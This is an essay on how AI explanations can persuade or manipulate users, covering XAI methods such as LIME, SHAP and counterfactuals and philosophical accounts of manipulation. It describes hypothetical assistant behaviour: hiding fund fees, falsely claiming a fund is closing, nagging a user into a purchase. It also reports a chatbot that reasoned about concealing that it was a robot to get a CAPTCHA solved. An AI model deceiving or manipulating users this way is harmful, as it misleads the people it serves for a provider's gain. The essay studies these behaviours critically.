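# Manipulation and persuasion in AI explanations: criteria for incorrect, biased and self-serving justification

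## What an AI explanation is and how it influences its user

An AI explanation is the information an AI system gives a user about why it produced an output, or why the user should accept it. For example, a bank's scoring model rejects a loan application, and the applicant receives a short list of reasons. A film service recommends a comedy and shows a line of praise below it. A chatbot suggests a product and adds a paragraph in its favour. In each case, the company or body that builds or runs the system (the provider) decides how the system explains its outputs.

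The research field behind such messages is called explainable AI, or XAI. It began with the expert systems of the 1980s, programs that drew conclusions from a store of specialist knowledge. It lost momentum, then revived in the 2010s, when machine-learning models became powerful and very hard to interpret. Much of the field treats explanations as protection, because users who can see the reasons for a recommendation have a chance to catch a bad one. Carli, Najjar and Calvaresi (2022), in *Risk and Exposure of XAI in Persuasion and Argumentation*, doubt that this protection is enough. An explanation also encourages the user to follow the recommendation, and a provider can misuse that influence to manipulate the user. Such misuse is difficult to tell apart from legitimate persuasion.

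### Two questions an explanation can answer

A user can ask why a system recommended something and why she should act on the recommendation, and the answers often differ. Tintarev and Masthoff (2012), in *Evaluating the effectiveness of explanations for recommender systems*, give the example of a film service that uses collaborative filtering, which finds people with similar ratings and suggests what they liked. The explanation "It is a funny comedy" may well help someone decide whether to watch the film, but it doesn't explain how the service found the film, because the algorithm compared ratings and may never have used the genre.

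In research on recommender systems, *Justification vs. Transparency* (Guesmi, Chatti and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two kinds of explanation. Transparency exposes the reasoning behind a recommendation. Justification gives a plausible reason why the item suits the user, and that reason may have no connection with the algorithm. The paper notes that providers often prefer justification because the algorithm is too complex to describe, is unintuitive, or contains details they want to protect. Users may not notice the difference, because a system can seem transparent to them without revealing anything about how it works.

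Philosophers draw a parallel distinction about people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) separates normative reasons, which favour an action, from motivating reasons, for which someone acts. Suppose a finance minister introduces a tax on sugary drinks that will reduce child obesity. That reduction is a normative reason for the tax, but if she is corrupt, her motivating reason might be that the tax will benefit her husband's low-sugar drinks company. If she then gave a speech about child obesity, everything she said could be true and a good reason for the tax, but her listeners would still not know why she introduced it.

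A true explanation of an output can also be a reason to reject it. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) describes a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on posts held back from training. The explanation showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

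Concern about justifications meant to convince users predates the current machine learning boom. The literature review *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019) names XPLAIN, an expert system from 1983, as one of the first to separate explanation from justification. The review warns that a justification can deceive when its purpose is to make the user believe a result, as with the claim that a system's knowledge came from the country's best physicians. Such a claim may get a system adopted without teaching users where it fails. However, a justification unrelated to the algorithm is not necessarily a flaw. Recommending a comedy because it is funny does no harm if the film is funny. Whether an explanation is true of the world is a separate question from whether it reports what actually produced the output, which researchers call faithfulness.

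### How explanations are made

Developers have several ways to make explanations, and each leaves the provider some room to choose what the user sees.

Feature attribution gives each input to a prediction a number for how much it contributed. In a medical example from Ribeiro and colleagues, a model predicts that a patient has flu. Their method, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), marks sneezing and headache as evidence for flu and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. LIME needs no access to the model's insides. It makes many altered copies of the case with some features removed, runs the model on each copy, gives more weight to copies that resemble the original, and fits a simple model to the results. Formally, it searches a class $G$ of simple models for the $g$ that minimises

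$$\mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g)$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ measures how badly $g$ imitates the original model $f$ in the neighbourhood $\pi_x$ of the case $x$, and $\Omega$ grows with the complexity of $g$. When $g$ is linear, its weights are the explanation.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which divides a prediction among the features. SHAP starts from a base value, the model's expected prediction before it has any information about the case. It then adds the features one at a time, records how much each changes the prediction, and averages those changes over every possible order. Suppose a model puts the average applicant's risk of default at 10%. A low income alone raises it to 20%, missed payments alone raise it to 30%, and both together raise it to 50%. Income adds 10 points if it comes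 first and 20 if it comes second, so its share is 15. Missed payments add 20 or 30, so their share is 25. The base value and the two shares add up to the prediction (10 + 15 + 25 = 50).

A real model may have hundreds of features, so someone has to choose which ones to mention to a rejected applicant. Researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed a procedure for selecting the reasons given in rejection notices, and *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) examines whether the setting justifies the choices behind this procedure.

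A counterfactual explanation describes a change in the facts that would have changed the output. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give the example of a loan applicant with an income of £30,000 who is told that she would have got the loan with an income of £45,000, all other variables being equal. Wachter and colleagues want explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, or find out what to change for next time, and none of this requires the provider to disclose the model's internal logic. Several counterfactuals can hold for one decision, but some are less useful than others. If the applicant is told that she would have got the loan had she been ten years younger, she learns nothing she can change. Wachter and colleagues think that a varied set of counterfactuals will often inform people better than the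 single smallest change.

A surrogate is a simple model that imitates a complicated one so that people can read it instead. A global surrogate approximates the model's overall behaviour, while a local surrogate approximates its behaviour around one prediction. LIME is a local surrogate, and Sokol, Santos-Rodriguez and Hepburn (2019), in *bLIMEy*, stress that it is only one of a family whose components a developer can swap. A surrogate's predictions can differ from the original model's. In an example from the survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Approaches* (2021), the original model puts a customer's probability of default at 1 and the LIME surrogate puts it at 0.99. The survey adds that such an approximation may be unsuitable where the law requires a complete explanation.

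Language models write explanations in ordinary prose. A chatbot will produce a fluent paragraph about why it recommended something, but the paragraph may have no link to whatever led to the recommendation. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, notes the concern that a model may leave out reasoning that mattered and instead give a justification that fits the user's stated preference. *FIRE* (2025) documents a different failure in recommender systems, whose generated explanations are often generic praise such as "this is a great movie".

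### Persuasive technology and the agreed goal

Persuasive technology is designed to steer people's behaviour, habits or choices. People use much of it willingly. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, point to the demand for educational coaching, weight management and skills training, which people sign up for because they want to be pushed. For example, someone who has told an app that she wants to run ten kilometres by June has little reason to object when it urges her to go running.

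The aim she gave the app is the agreed goal, which is the aim that the user stated or accepted and that the recommendation should serve. In Carli and colleagues' account of persuasion, a persuasive system starts from this goal and uses evidence and examples to show that the recommended option is the best way to reach it. The user stays free to ignore the advice or do the opposite.

Providers' own goals also shape explanations. Tintarev and Masthoff list seven aims for explanations, including effectiveness ("Help users make good decisions") and persuasiveness ("Convince users to try or buy"), and warn that making an explanation more persuasive may make it less effective. Jannach, Jugovac and Nunes (2019) trace the aims of acceptance and persuasion back to an earlier list of purposes that Buchanan and Shortliffe drew up for expert systems.

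Tintarev and Masthoff measure effectiveness with a test from Bilgic and Mooney. A user rates an item based on its explanation, tries the item, and rates it again. If she gives a film 6 out of 7 before watching it and 3 afterwards, the explanation was persuasive but ineffective because it led her to overrate the film.

Explanations do influence people, at least when the stakes are low. Tintarev and Masthoff cite a film study by Herlocker and colleagues in which mentioning a favourite actor or actress had a strong persuasive effect, though users varied a good deal. They also cite Carenini and Moore, who found that people were more likely to choose a house when the arguments matched what they cared about, such as location. Neither study tested whether people ended up happy with what they chose. Tintarev and Masthoff examined this in their own experiments on films and cameras and found, contrary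 to their expectation, that tailoring explanations to the user made them less effective, though it may have left users more satisfied. User satisfaction is therefore weak evidence that an explanation helped.

Persuasiveness alone does not make an explanation suspect. Polleti, de Souza and Cozman (2020), in *Why should I not follow you?*, observe that recommender systems tend to argue only for the product. They built a recommender that also gives reasons against the product, and in their experiment with human subjects, trust, engagement and persuasion improved.

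### Persuasion, manipulation and coercion

Coercion is the easiest of the three to distinguish. Kiener's *Coercion* defines it as the use of force or threats to control a person's actions. El-Sayed and colleagues describe it as influence through "irresistible incentives", while Carli and colleagues use the opposite phrase, "resistible incentive", for persuasion. Rational persuasion is influence by reasons that the person can weigh and reject. El-Sayed and colleagues use "persuasion" more broadly, to include manipulation, but keeping the word for the rational kind is less confusing.

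A first working definition of manipulation is influence that is neither coercion nor rational persuasion and that people commonly think is wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) lists everyday tactics, including exaggerating the advantages of an option, making someone feel guilty for preferring another, nagging her, and making her doubt her own judgement. Philosophers dispute what these tactics have in common, and *An Elusive Concept* (2025) raises the suspicion that no definition will capture it. Real conversations also mix manipulation with rational persuasion. El-Sayed and colleagues describe a fitness coach who cites sound evidence for exercise but also shames the client about her body.

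### Ana and the two funds

Ana has 10,000 euros and wants as much as possible after five years. She tells this to an AI investment assistant, and it becomes the agreed goal. She can choose between two funds that both earn 5% a year before fees. Fund A charges 1.2% a year and fund B charges 0.2%. If we simply subtract the fee from the return, her money grows by 3.8% a year in A and by 4.8% in B:

$$10{,}000 \times 1.038^5 \approx 12{,}050 \qquad 10{,}000 \times 1.048^5 \approx 12{,}642$$

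Fund B leaves her about 592 euros better off. Real funds do not earn a steady 5%, but the example uses a fixed rate so that there is no doubt about which fund serves her goal. The assistant recommends one of the two funds and explains why. Its provider may earn a commission when a customer buys fund A.

Suppose the assistant recommends A because of the commission. A true reason for Ana to buy A might be that it earns 5% a year before fees, but an account of why the assistant picked A would have to mention the commission. A feature attribution would list the commission as the item that put A ahead, since the returns are equal and the fees count against A. A counterfactual explanation would be that the assistant would have recommended B if A had paid no commission. The provider decides which of these Ana sees.

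Nobody threatens Ana, so this is not coercion. The assistant could falsely tell her that A is the cheaper fund. It could mention A's 5% but omit the fees. It could disclose both funds' fees and the commission and still recommend A. Or it could recommend B and give her the correct figures. To decide which of these explanations would manipulate her, Carli and colleagues would check whether the explanation is incorrect or biased, whether the goal has moved away from the one Ana agreed to, or both.

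## Where philosophers draw the line between manipulation and persuasion

The working definition describes manipulation mostly by what it is not, which is too little to settle whether the assistant manipulated Ana. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on manipulation, which Robert Noggle revised in March 2026, separates two questions. The identification question is which influences count as manipulation. The evaluation question is whether manipulation is wrong, and why. Treating them as one question leads to absurd results. Somebody who dresses up for a job interview influences people without coercing them or giving them much of a reason, and hardly anyone minds. But if every influence other than coercion and rational persuasion were manipulation, and all manipulation were wrong, then dressing up for the interview would be wrong.

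Philosophers have proposed several answers to the identification question. Noggle defends one of them, so he assesses the others as a participant in the debate, though he also reports the objections to his own view.

### Hidden influence

Coercion and rational persuasion both happen in the open. A robber needs his victim to notice the gun, and someone who argues for a point needs her listener to follow the argument. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) contrasts manipulation with both, defining it as influencing someone's decisions intentionally and covertly by exploiting weak points in how she decides. An influence is covert if she isn't conscious of it and couldn't easily become conscious of it by trying to work out what was affecting her. For example, a man who wants his partner to clean the house says that the partner's mother is coming to visit.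 The trick works only while the partner doesn't know about it. The definition also fits how people talk, since they say they feel played when they find out later.

Much manipulation isn't hidden, though. Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, retells a case from Anne Barnhill. Janice has booked a holiday in New York, which her father Mike thinks is too dangerous. Over a weekend he keeps telling her that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes, and she feels so guilty that she cancels. In a harsher case, from Moti Gorin, two colleagues are competing for a promotion, and one is a recovering alcoholic. The other drinks in front of her, offers her drinks, praises drunkenness and doesn't hide why. She relapses and loses the promotion. Klenk adds the case of Zaire, an expert in online marketing who sees more and more ads for baby products as she approaches thirty. She knows exactly how the targeting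 works, but she still starts to doubt her decision not to have children.

Susser and colleagues suspect that people who seem to tempt or guilt others openly have usually tried to hide their strategy and failed. They treat the attempt to hide as central to manipulation, although they would say that the manipulation succeeds only if the target stays unaware. This doesn't account for Mike or the drinking colleague, who never tried to hide anything. A defender of their view could instead call open guilt trips a kind of coercion, an option Jongepier and Klenk (2022) discuss in *Online manipulation*. But if Janice had gone to New York, at worst her parents would have worried and she would have felt guilty, which falls far short of a threat.

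Klenk also objects to the view that manipulation must be hidden on grounds that don't depend on intuitions about guilt trips. Suppose a car salesman plays on a customer's pride by asking her to imagine her colleagues' faces when she drives up, and she sees through it. On this view, her noticing means it wasn't manipulation, even though he would have done exactly the same to a more trusting customer. Klenk thinks this wrongly puts the burden on targets. It suggests that they have failed morally when they could have noticed and didn't, and that educating the public could end manipulation without anyone restraining the manipulators.

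I think these objections succeed against hiddenness as a defining feature, but they leave it a good warning sign.

Jongepier and Klenk point out that both sides can agree on this much, because people find it harder to resist an influence they don't know about.

An explanation is manipulative under this test if it influences the user in a way she doesn't see and couldn't easily discover. An assistant that recommends fund A without mentioning the commission is therefore manipulating her. If the provider discloses the commission on page 40 of its terms, the answer depends on what counts as "easily". An assistant that mentions the commission prominently and then openly plays on her fear of poverty for three paragraphs is not manipulating her under this test.

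### Non-rational influence

Persuasion works by giving reasons, so manipulation seems to work some other way. In the strictest version of this idea, manipulation bypasses reasoning altogether, as a subliminal "Drink Coke" message would if it sent people to the shop without any thought. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that such techniques almost certainly work far less well than people imagine. The bigger problem with this idea is that people subjected to ordinary manipulation still reason about what to do, as Janice did when she thought about her trip all weekend.

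In looser versions, manipulation interferes with deliberation without stopping it. The philosopher Joseph Raz wrote that it "perverts the way that person reaches decisions, forms preferences, or adopts goals". The legal scholar Cass Sunstein's definition, which Klenk quotes, is that an influence is manipulative to the extent that it fails to "sufficiently engage or appeal to" the target's capacity for reflection and deliberation. This makes manipulation a matter of degree. Klenk objects that Sunstein needs a theory of appropriate influence to say how much engagement is sufficient, and that he leaves this theory implicit.

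Some influences seem acceptable even though they appeal very little to reflection. A smoker may learn nothing new from graphic pictures of diseased lungs. The pictures work through fear and disgust, but it is far from obvious that they manipulate her. Appeals to the Golden Rule are similar. When a parent asks a child who has hit his brother how he would feel if someone hit him, the parent is trying to produce a feeling, and few people would call that manipulation.

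The usual reply is to count some emotions as responses to reasons. Lung cancer is frightening, so a smoker who feels afraid has understood something about her situation. Jongepier and Klenk make the same point about anger at an injustice. With this change, the account no longer treats frightening smoking warnings as manipulation, but it must now explain which emotional appeals are rational. The Stanford Encyclopedia observes that this is close to the question the account was supposed to answer.

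Asking whether an explanation gives the user something to think about can also miss a plain lie, though it will catch a picture of a happy retired couple beside the "buy" button. The partner who cleans the house because he was told his mother is coming reasons well from a false belief. So does Ana, if the assistant gives her a table with the two funds' fees swapped and she compares them carefully before buying A.

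### Trickery

Trickery accounts deal with lies much better. In a 1995 paper quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia, Claudia Mills wrote that a manipulator offers "bad reasons, disguised as good, or faulty arguments, disguised as sound". Noggle proposed a broader account in 1996, in which beliefs, desires and emotions each have standards, and manipulation is the attempt to make someone's fall short of them. A belief falls short if it is false, and an emotion does if it doesn't suit the situation. Attention can also go wrong, when someone dwells on a minor consideration and neglects a more important one. Barnhill's 2014 definition is similar, but she adds that falling short in this way is typically, or in the circumstances probably, not in the person's self-interest.

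Shakespeare's Iago is the model case of manipulation. He plants a handkerchief to make Othello think his wife is unfaithful, and Othello develops a false belief, an unwarranted suspicion and a murderous jealousy. Under this account, the smoking warnings are not manipulative, because a smoker's fear of cancer fits the danger.

Philosophers disagree about whose standards determine whether an influence is manipulative. Mills requires the manipulator to know that the reasons are bad, and Noggle's 1996 account applies the standards that the manipulator accepts. Jason Hanna judges by whether the reason or mental state is actually faulty, whatever the influencer thinks of it. Barnhill suspects that ordinary usage is inconsistent on this point.

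Whether a human adviser counts as manipulative can depend on whether we judge the adviser's reasons by the facts or by the adviser's own standards. One adviser sincerely believes that expensive funds have better managers, and tells Ana to buy fund A for that reason. By the facts, he has given her a bad reason and can be accused of manipulation, but by his own standards he has made an honest mistake. A second adviser thinks that only fools worry about fees, but mentions fund B's low fee because she knows that customers fall for it. The low fee is an excellent reason for Ana, but on Noggle's 1996 version the adviser has tried to manipulate her.

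Jongepier and Klenk note two advantages of judging manipulation by the influencer's own standards. This approach keeps manipulation parallel to deception, which also depends on what the deceiver believes is true, and it means we don't have to establish objective standards for every belief and emotion. The influencer's standards are awkward to apply to software, though, because it may have no opinion about whether a reason is good. It is easier to check the text of an explanation against objective standards, but they risk treating every honest error as manipulation.

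Neither version accounts well for nagging, charm, peer pressure or emotional blackmail. Jongepier and Klenk explain that pressure creates real reasons. If a friend will sulk for a week unless you come to her party, that is a real reason to go, and you make no error by considering it. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports Michael Cholbi's suggestion for extending the account. Resisting temptation wears people down, so they may form intentions that don't reflect their considered values, and we could call those intentions faulty. This might explain the case of a parent who buys a phone after a month of nagging, but not that of someone who calmly decides that the party is less bad than the sulking.

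Someone checking an explanation for trickery would ask whether it presents bad reasons as good ones. A bad reason can still be true. For example, it may be true that "Fund A earns 5% a year before fees", but that is no reason to prefer Fund A if Fund B earns the same.

### Failure to track reasons

Gorin describes a case that is hard to call trickery of this kind. A politician who doesn't care about the environment finds out that voters do, gives them good arguments for protecting it, and wins office. Jongepier and Klenk use the case to argue against the idea that manipulation bypasses reason, since the voters accepted good arguments for a true conclusion. If the politician manipulated them, the fault must lie in how she chose what to tell them.

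Gorin (2018) defines manipulation as a process of influence that "deliberately fails to track reasons". The politician's arguments happened to be good, but she picked them because they won votes, and presumably she would have argued for coal if the polls had favoured it. Not everyone will agree that this is manipulation. A barrister who argues well for a client she privately doubts does something similar, and we think she is doing her job. The difference may be that everyone in court knows her role.

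Massimo Renzo's 2025 version concerns what happens to the target. As the Stanford Encyclopedia reports it, a manipulator intentionally interferes with someone's efforts to respond to her reasons, so that she either fails to do what she has reason to do or does it for the wrong reason. On this view manipulation uses the target's reasoning rather than bypassing it, just as Iago needs Othello to draw conclusions from the handkerchief. The clause about wrong reasons matters for AI explanations. If fund B is the right one for Ana, but the assistant gets her to buy it by falsely telling her that fund A is about to close, Renzo's definition still covers the case because she bought the right fund for the wrong reason.

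It less clearly covers the politician. Her voters responded to good reasons for protecting the environment, but those are good reasons to vote for her only if she will act on them. If she keeps her promises, it is hard to see how the voters fell short. Gorin and Renzo seem to disagree about that case.

The Stanford Encyclopedia raises the more basic objection that there are many kinds of reasons and these accounts don't say which kind counts. Suppose Ana wrongly believes that high fees are a sign of quality. Given that belief, fund A's 1.2% fee is a reason to buy it, but in fact it is a reason not to. An assistant that truthfully points out the higher fee, knowing how she will interpret it, responds to the reasons she thinks she has and undermines the ones she actually has. Moral reasons complicate this further. If fund B holds tobacco shares, an explanation that covers only the returns addresses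 her financial reasons and ignores any moral ones she may have.

For recommendations, the reasons that count are primarily facts about which option best serves the agreed goal. This criterion doesn't help when a user has several aims or has stated the wrong one, but it is more guidance than we have in most human conversations.

Tracking also suggests a test that doesn't require knowing anyone's intentions. We can change the facts that bear on the user's goal and check whether the recommendation and its explanation change with them. If the assistant recommends fund A when A is the expensive fund and still recommends it when A is the cheap one, with a new argument each time, then its explanations don't track Ana's reasons. Gorin's definition also requires the failure to be deliberate, which this test wouldn't show. Klenk's own account instead requires that the manipulator be careless about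 whether their influence reveals reasons.

### Pressure and the Mistake Account

Nearly every account so far has trouble handling nagging and sulking, so some philosophers start from these cases. In a 1986 book on informed consent, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia, Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a doctor who makes it clear that he will be upset if his patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced she needs it, but takes it to stay on good terms with him. Faden, Beauchamp and King place manipulation between persuasion, which exerts no pressure, and coercion, which exerts pressure the target can hardly resist.

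Pressure can't be the complete definition of manipulation, because Iago manipulates Othello without pressuring him. Most supporters of the pressure account claim only that pressure is one way to manipulate. Joel Rudinow had already combined pressure with deception in 1978, when he defined manipulation as influence by deception or by playing on a supposed weakness. A two-part definition covers more cases, but it doesn't explain why we use the same word for tricking people and for wearing them down.

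In his Mistake Account (2025), Noggle tries to explain why trickery and pressure can both be manipulation. He argues that in both cases the manipulator gets the target to make a mistake. In trickery, the mistake is a faulty mental state, such as a false belief. In manipulative pressure, it is akrasia, or acting against one's own better judgement. For example, a parent might buy a child a phone after a month of nagging while still thinking the child shouldn't have one.

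The doctor's patient is a harder case for Noggle. If she weighs up the drug and the doctor's goodwill and decides that the goodwill is worth it, she acts on her judgement, so there is no akrasia. Noggle could say that she gives the doctor's mood more weight than it deserves, which would be a faulty mental state, or deny that the doctor manipulated her. Neither answer seems outrageous, but the second gives up an example that Faden and colleagues thought was typical. The Stanford Encyclopedia leaves open whether the claim about akrasia will convince people, and cites Shlomo Cohen's doubts.

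On a pressure account, we look at how hard an explanation makes it to say no. On the Mistake Account, we also look at whether a user who follows the explanation would be making an error, either in what she believes or in acting against what she believes. Suppose the assistant has told Ana everything about both funds, but asks her every morning whether she really wants to miss out on A. After two weeks she buys A to stop the messages, though she still thinks B is better. This is manipulation on the Mistake Account, even though the assistant hid nothing and said nothing false.

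### Doing without a definition

Felicia Ackerman concluded in 1995 that no definition of this kind will work. She used the term "combinatorial vagueness" for words that depend on a list of features, with no rule for which combinations are enough. For manipulation, the list includes deceptiveness, pressure, shrewdness, playing on non-rational impulses and interfering with rational deliberation. She argued that no single feature is necessary or sufficient.

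Cohen's 2025 book develops this view at length. He treats manipulation as a cluster concept, so that an influence counts as more or less manipulative depending on how closely it resembles the clearest examples. What ties the examples together, in his view, is a metaphor he calls "mechanification", the idea of operating a person as if she were a machine. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the features that make the metaphor apt include:

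- an intention to influence the target in this mechanical way
- getting into the target's head
- exploiting her psychological vulnerabilities
- a lack of transparency
- effects that she doesn't want
- a departure from what people would expect in the situation.

An influence can have more or fewer of these, and most of them come in degrees, so there is no sharp boundary.

This view explains why every definition runs into counterexamples, but it gives little guidance on borderline cases, where one person can call an explanation manipulative and another can deny it without either misusing the word. Jongepier and Klenk also point out that if manipulative acts have no feature in common, there may be no single moral reason against all of them.

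They also quote a comparison that makes this look less serious, which is that geologists study mountains even though nobody can say exactly where a hill becomes a mountain. Jongepier and Klenk, in *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation*, summarise more practical advice from Barnhill. When someone calls an influence manipulative, we should find out what worries her about it and then ask whether influence of that form is a problem. Sunstein takes a similar approach in law. He doubts that a precise definition can capture the everyday concept, but he proposes a legal right against manipulation and thinks an approximate definition is good enough for that purpose.

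We would ask which of these features an explanation has, how strongly it has them, and how closely the whole resembles a clear case of manipulation. The assistant's daily messages to Ana put a lot of pressure on her but conceal little. If it had swapped the fees in a table instead, it would have concealed a lot with little pressure. Barnhill's advice seems right for both cases. A reviewer who reports "it nags people until they give in" has told the provider what to fix, even if not everyone would call it manipulation.

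### When manipulation helps its target

None of these accounts makes manipulation wrong by definition. Allen Wood has argued against doing so. One of his reasons, as Jongepier and Klenk explain it, is that if "manipulative" just meant "wrongfully influencing", then saying that a website is objectionable because it manipulates people would explain very little. Wood also describes a politician who silences a heckler through skilful manipulation when he could have had security remove the heckler. We may well applaud the politician and still call what he did manipulation.

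Whether an influence is manipulative is a separate question from whether it is justified, and cases where the target benefits show this most clearly. Susser and colleagues think that a cafeteria plausibly manipulates its customers when it puts healthier food at eye level, because the placement works outside their awareness and exploits a bias. They add that the benefits may justify it. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a woman who has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and a friend who uses a manipulative tactic to stop her. It seems plausible that the friend did the right thing overall, but that helping her in some other way would have been better.

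That double verdict fits the view that manipulation is wrong *pro tanto*, meaning that there is always something to be said against it, but other considerations can outweigh this. A weaker view is that manipulation is wrong only *prima facie*, meaning that there is a presumption against it, which lapses completely in some situations, as when a footballer feints to send a defender the wrong way. Marcia Baron combines the two views, holding that the presumption sometimes lapses and that, where it holds, other considerations can still outweigh the wrong. Cohen goes further and denies that manipulation is even typically bad, because he counts as manipulation many of the small kindnesses that make social life easier, such as quieting someone's insecurities.

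If a manipulator can wrong someone while helping her, harm can't be the only thing wrong with manipulation. Many philosophers explain the wrong in terms of autonomy, although *Autonomy and online manipulation* argues that the target of manipulation can remain fully autonomous. Renzo thinks manipulation is wrong because even a manipulator who pursues my happiness imposes that end on me and doesn't leave me free to decide whether and how to pursue it. Sophie Gibert thinks manipulation itself never makes an act wrong, and that wrongful manipulation always infringes some other right.

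When the assistant lies about fund A closing and Ana buys fund B, it has manipulated her rather than persuaded her, even though she gains 592 euros. Her gain is relevant to how bad the manipulation was, and perhaps to whether anything could excuse it.

The opposite inference, from a foolish choice to manipulation, is just as unsafe. The Stanford Encyclopedia recounts Sarah Skwire's criticism of the economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller, who described various sales practices as manipulative. Skwire accused them of inferring manipulation from consumer choices that they themselves thought foolish, and of showing contempt for people poorer than they are. If Ana reads an accurate comparison of the two funds and buys A anyway, she may have a reason she never told the assistant. To show that the assistant manipulated her, we would have to point to something in how it influenced her, not just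 to her choice of the worse fund.

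## Whether a system can manipulate without intending to

Several definitions of manipulation depend on what the manipulator intends. This is awkward for an AI assistant, which may not intend anything. Put as an argument, the difficulty is this:

1. To manipulate someone is to influence her intentionally.
2. AI systems have no intentions.
3. Therefore AI systems cannot manipulate anyone.

One could accept the conclusion and say that the people behind the system do the manipulating. That works if a manager orders the investment assistant to hide fund A's fees. It works less well for a hypothetical case in Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024), which summarises an argument by the philosophers Pepp, Sterken, McKeever and Michaelson. An engineer at Instagram builds an algorithm to suggest videos and advertisements that interest people, as measured by viewing time and clicks.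 After training, it shows Americans of all political views far-right videos urging insurrection, next to advertisements for guns, because even people who find the videos repulsive keep watching. The engineer didn't expect this and wasn't trying to manipulate anyone, yet something seems to have manipulated the viewers.

The same could happen to Ana. Suppose the provider trains the assistant to earn commission, and the assistant learns to leave out the fees. Nobody at the company chose this omission or knows about it. To say that the assistant manipulates her, we have to accept either that systems have intentions in some modest sense or that manipulation doesn't require intentions.

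### Intentions in a modest sense

In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) describe manipulation along four axes: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. They say a system intends a behaviour if we can understand the system as planning how that behaviour affects some objective. They add that this definition implies nothing about machine minds or moral status.

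Under one definition they discuss, by their co-author Henry Ashton, a system intends a result if it has alternatives, can observe whether the result occurs, foresees that its action will cause the result, and benefits from it. Ana's assistant meets three of these conditions, since it could have recommended fund B, it registers each sale, and a sale raises its score. It is much harder to establish whether the assistant foresees that omitting the fees will produce the sale, because language models have no explicit model of the world that researchers could read.

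A system's output sometimes suggests a plan. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini et al., 2024) recounts a case in which a chatbot needed a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out bots. Its written reasoning included the sentence "I should not reveal that I am a robot", followed by the idea of making up an excuse. This is good evidence of intent in the modest sense, provided the reasoning influenced what the chatbot did next.

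Berger (2026), in *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*, applies a similar idea to deception. "G-beliefs" and "g-desires" are any states that guide a system's behaviour in the way beliefs and desires do. A system strategically deceives someone if its behaviour gives her a false belief or keeps her from the true one, and it behaves this way because it g-desires that outcome, g-believes the behaviour will produce it, and g-believes the truth itself. An assistant that hid the fees could meet this definition, but one that merely nagged could not, because the definition covers only deception, which is narrower than manipulation.

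On Berger's account, even a thermostat has g-beliefs and g-desires, though with extremely limited content. A defender of the original argument can reply that premise 1 was about the kind of intention for which we blame people, and thermostats don't have that. Carroll and colleagues also hold designers, rather than the systems themselves, responsible for safety, however unpredictable the systems become.

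### Klenk's indifference view

Klenk (2023), in *Algorithmic transparency and manipulation*, rejects the first premise. He defines manipulation as influence that aims at an effect by means not chosen to reveal reasons to the target. Revealing reasons means showing someone what counts for or against a belief or action. Suppose a politician puts foreign-looking people in an advertisement because the image will stir up xenophobia. He isn't trying to show voters why they should support him, so he manipulates them, even if he doesn't want to trick or harm them and would use a sound argument instead if it won more votes.

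The aim doesn't have to be anyone's conscious purpose. *Rethinking Manipulation* (Klenk, 2024) gives the example of a subscription that customers find very hard to cancel. The design's function is to lock them in, and this explains the design even if no individual intended it. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (Klenk, 2024) adds the example of automated A/B testing, in which software tries different versions of a web page on visitors and installs the one that works best. The site's owner wants sales and may never look at the winning page. If that page relies on a manipulative design, no one counts as a manipulator on an account that requires an intention to trick. On the indifference view, the owner has acted manipulatively by not caring how the page gets its sales.

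Klenk accepts two conclusions that many people will find surprising. Suppose a provider sincerely wants Ana to understand the funds and writes a long explanation of how fees compound, but she misreads it and buys fund A. On Klenk's account, the provider has not manipulated her, because it chose the explanation to reveal reasons. Klenk does count it as manipulation if another provider shows her a clear table of fees only because tables make the company look honest, and the table leads her to fund B, even though it contained the information she needed.

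Whether an explanation is manipulative depends on the motive for choosing the particular means, which may differ from the motive for explaining at all. Klenk imagines an organisation that discloses how its algorithm works because it thinks this is right, but uses videos rather than text to win favour with users and scholars. Choosing videos for that reason is manipulative, but choosing them because they help people understand would not be.

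Klenk defends the verdict about lucky explanations by pointing out that a deceiver can accidentally make people believe the truth. The comparison seems too weak to support the verdict. If a man lies about the time but happens to give the right time because his watch is wrong, we would normally say that he tried to deceive and failed. Similarly, the provider with the table may have the wrong attitude towards Ana without having manipulated her. Klenk could appeal instead to Gorin's politician, who uses good arguments only because they win votes, and whom he does consider manipulative, but people disagree about her too.

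If Klenk is right, nobody can identify manipulation from the text of an explanation alone. His example is the sentence "you promised to give it to me!", which may be part of a guilt trip or a harmless conversation. He suggests comparing what the system produced with what it would have produced if the aim had been to reveal reasons. For Ana, such an explanation would include both funds' fees, so an assistant that mentions only fund A's 5% return looks indifferent. But an explanation can pass this test and still be manipulative by Klenk's definition, as the table that the provider chose for its looks would.

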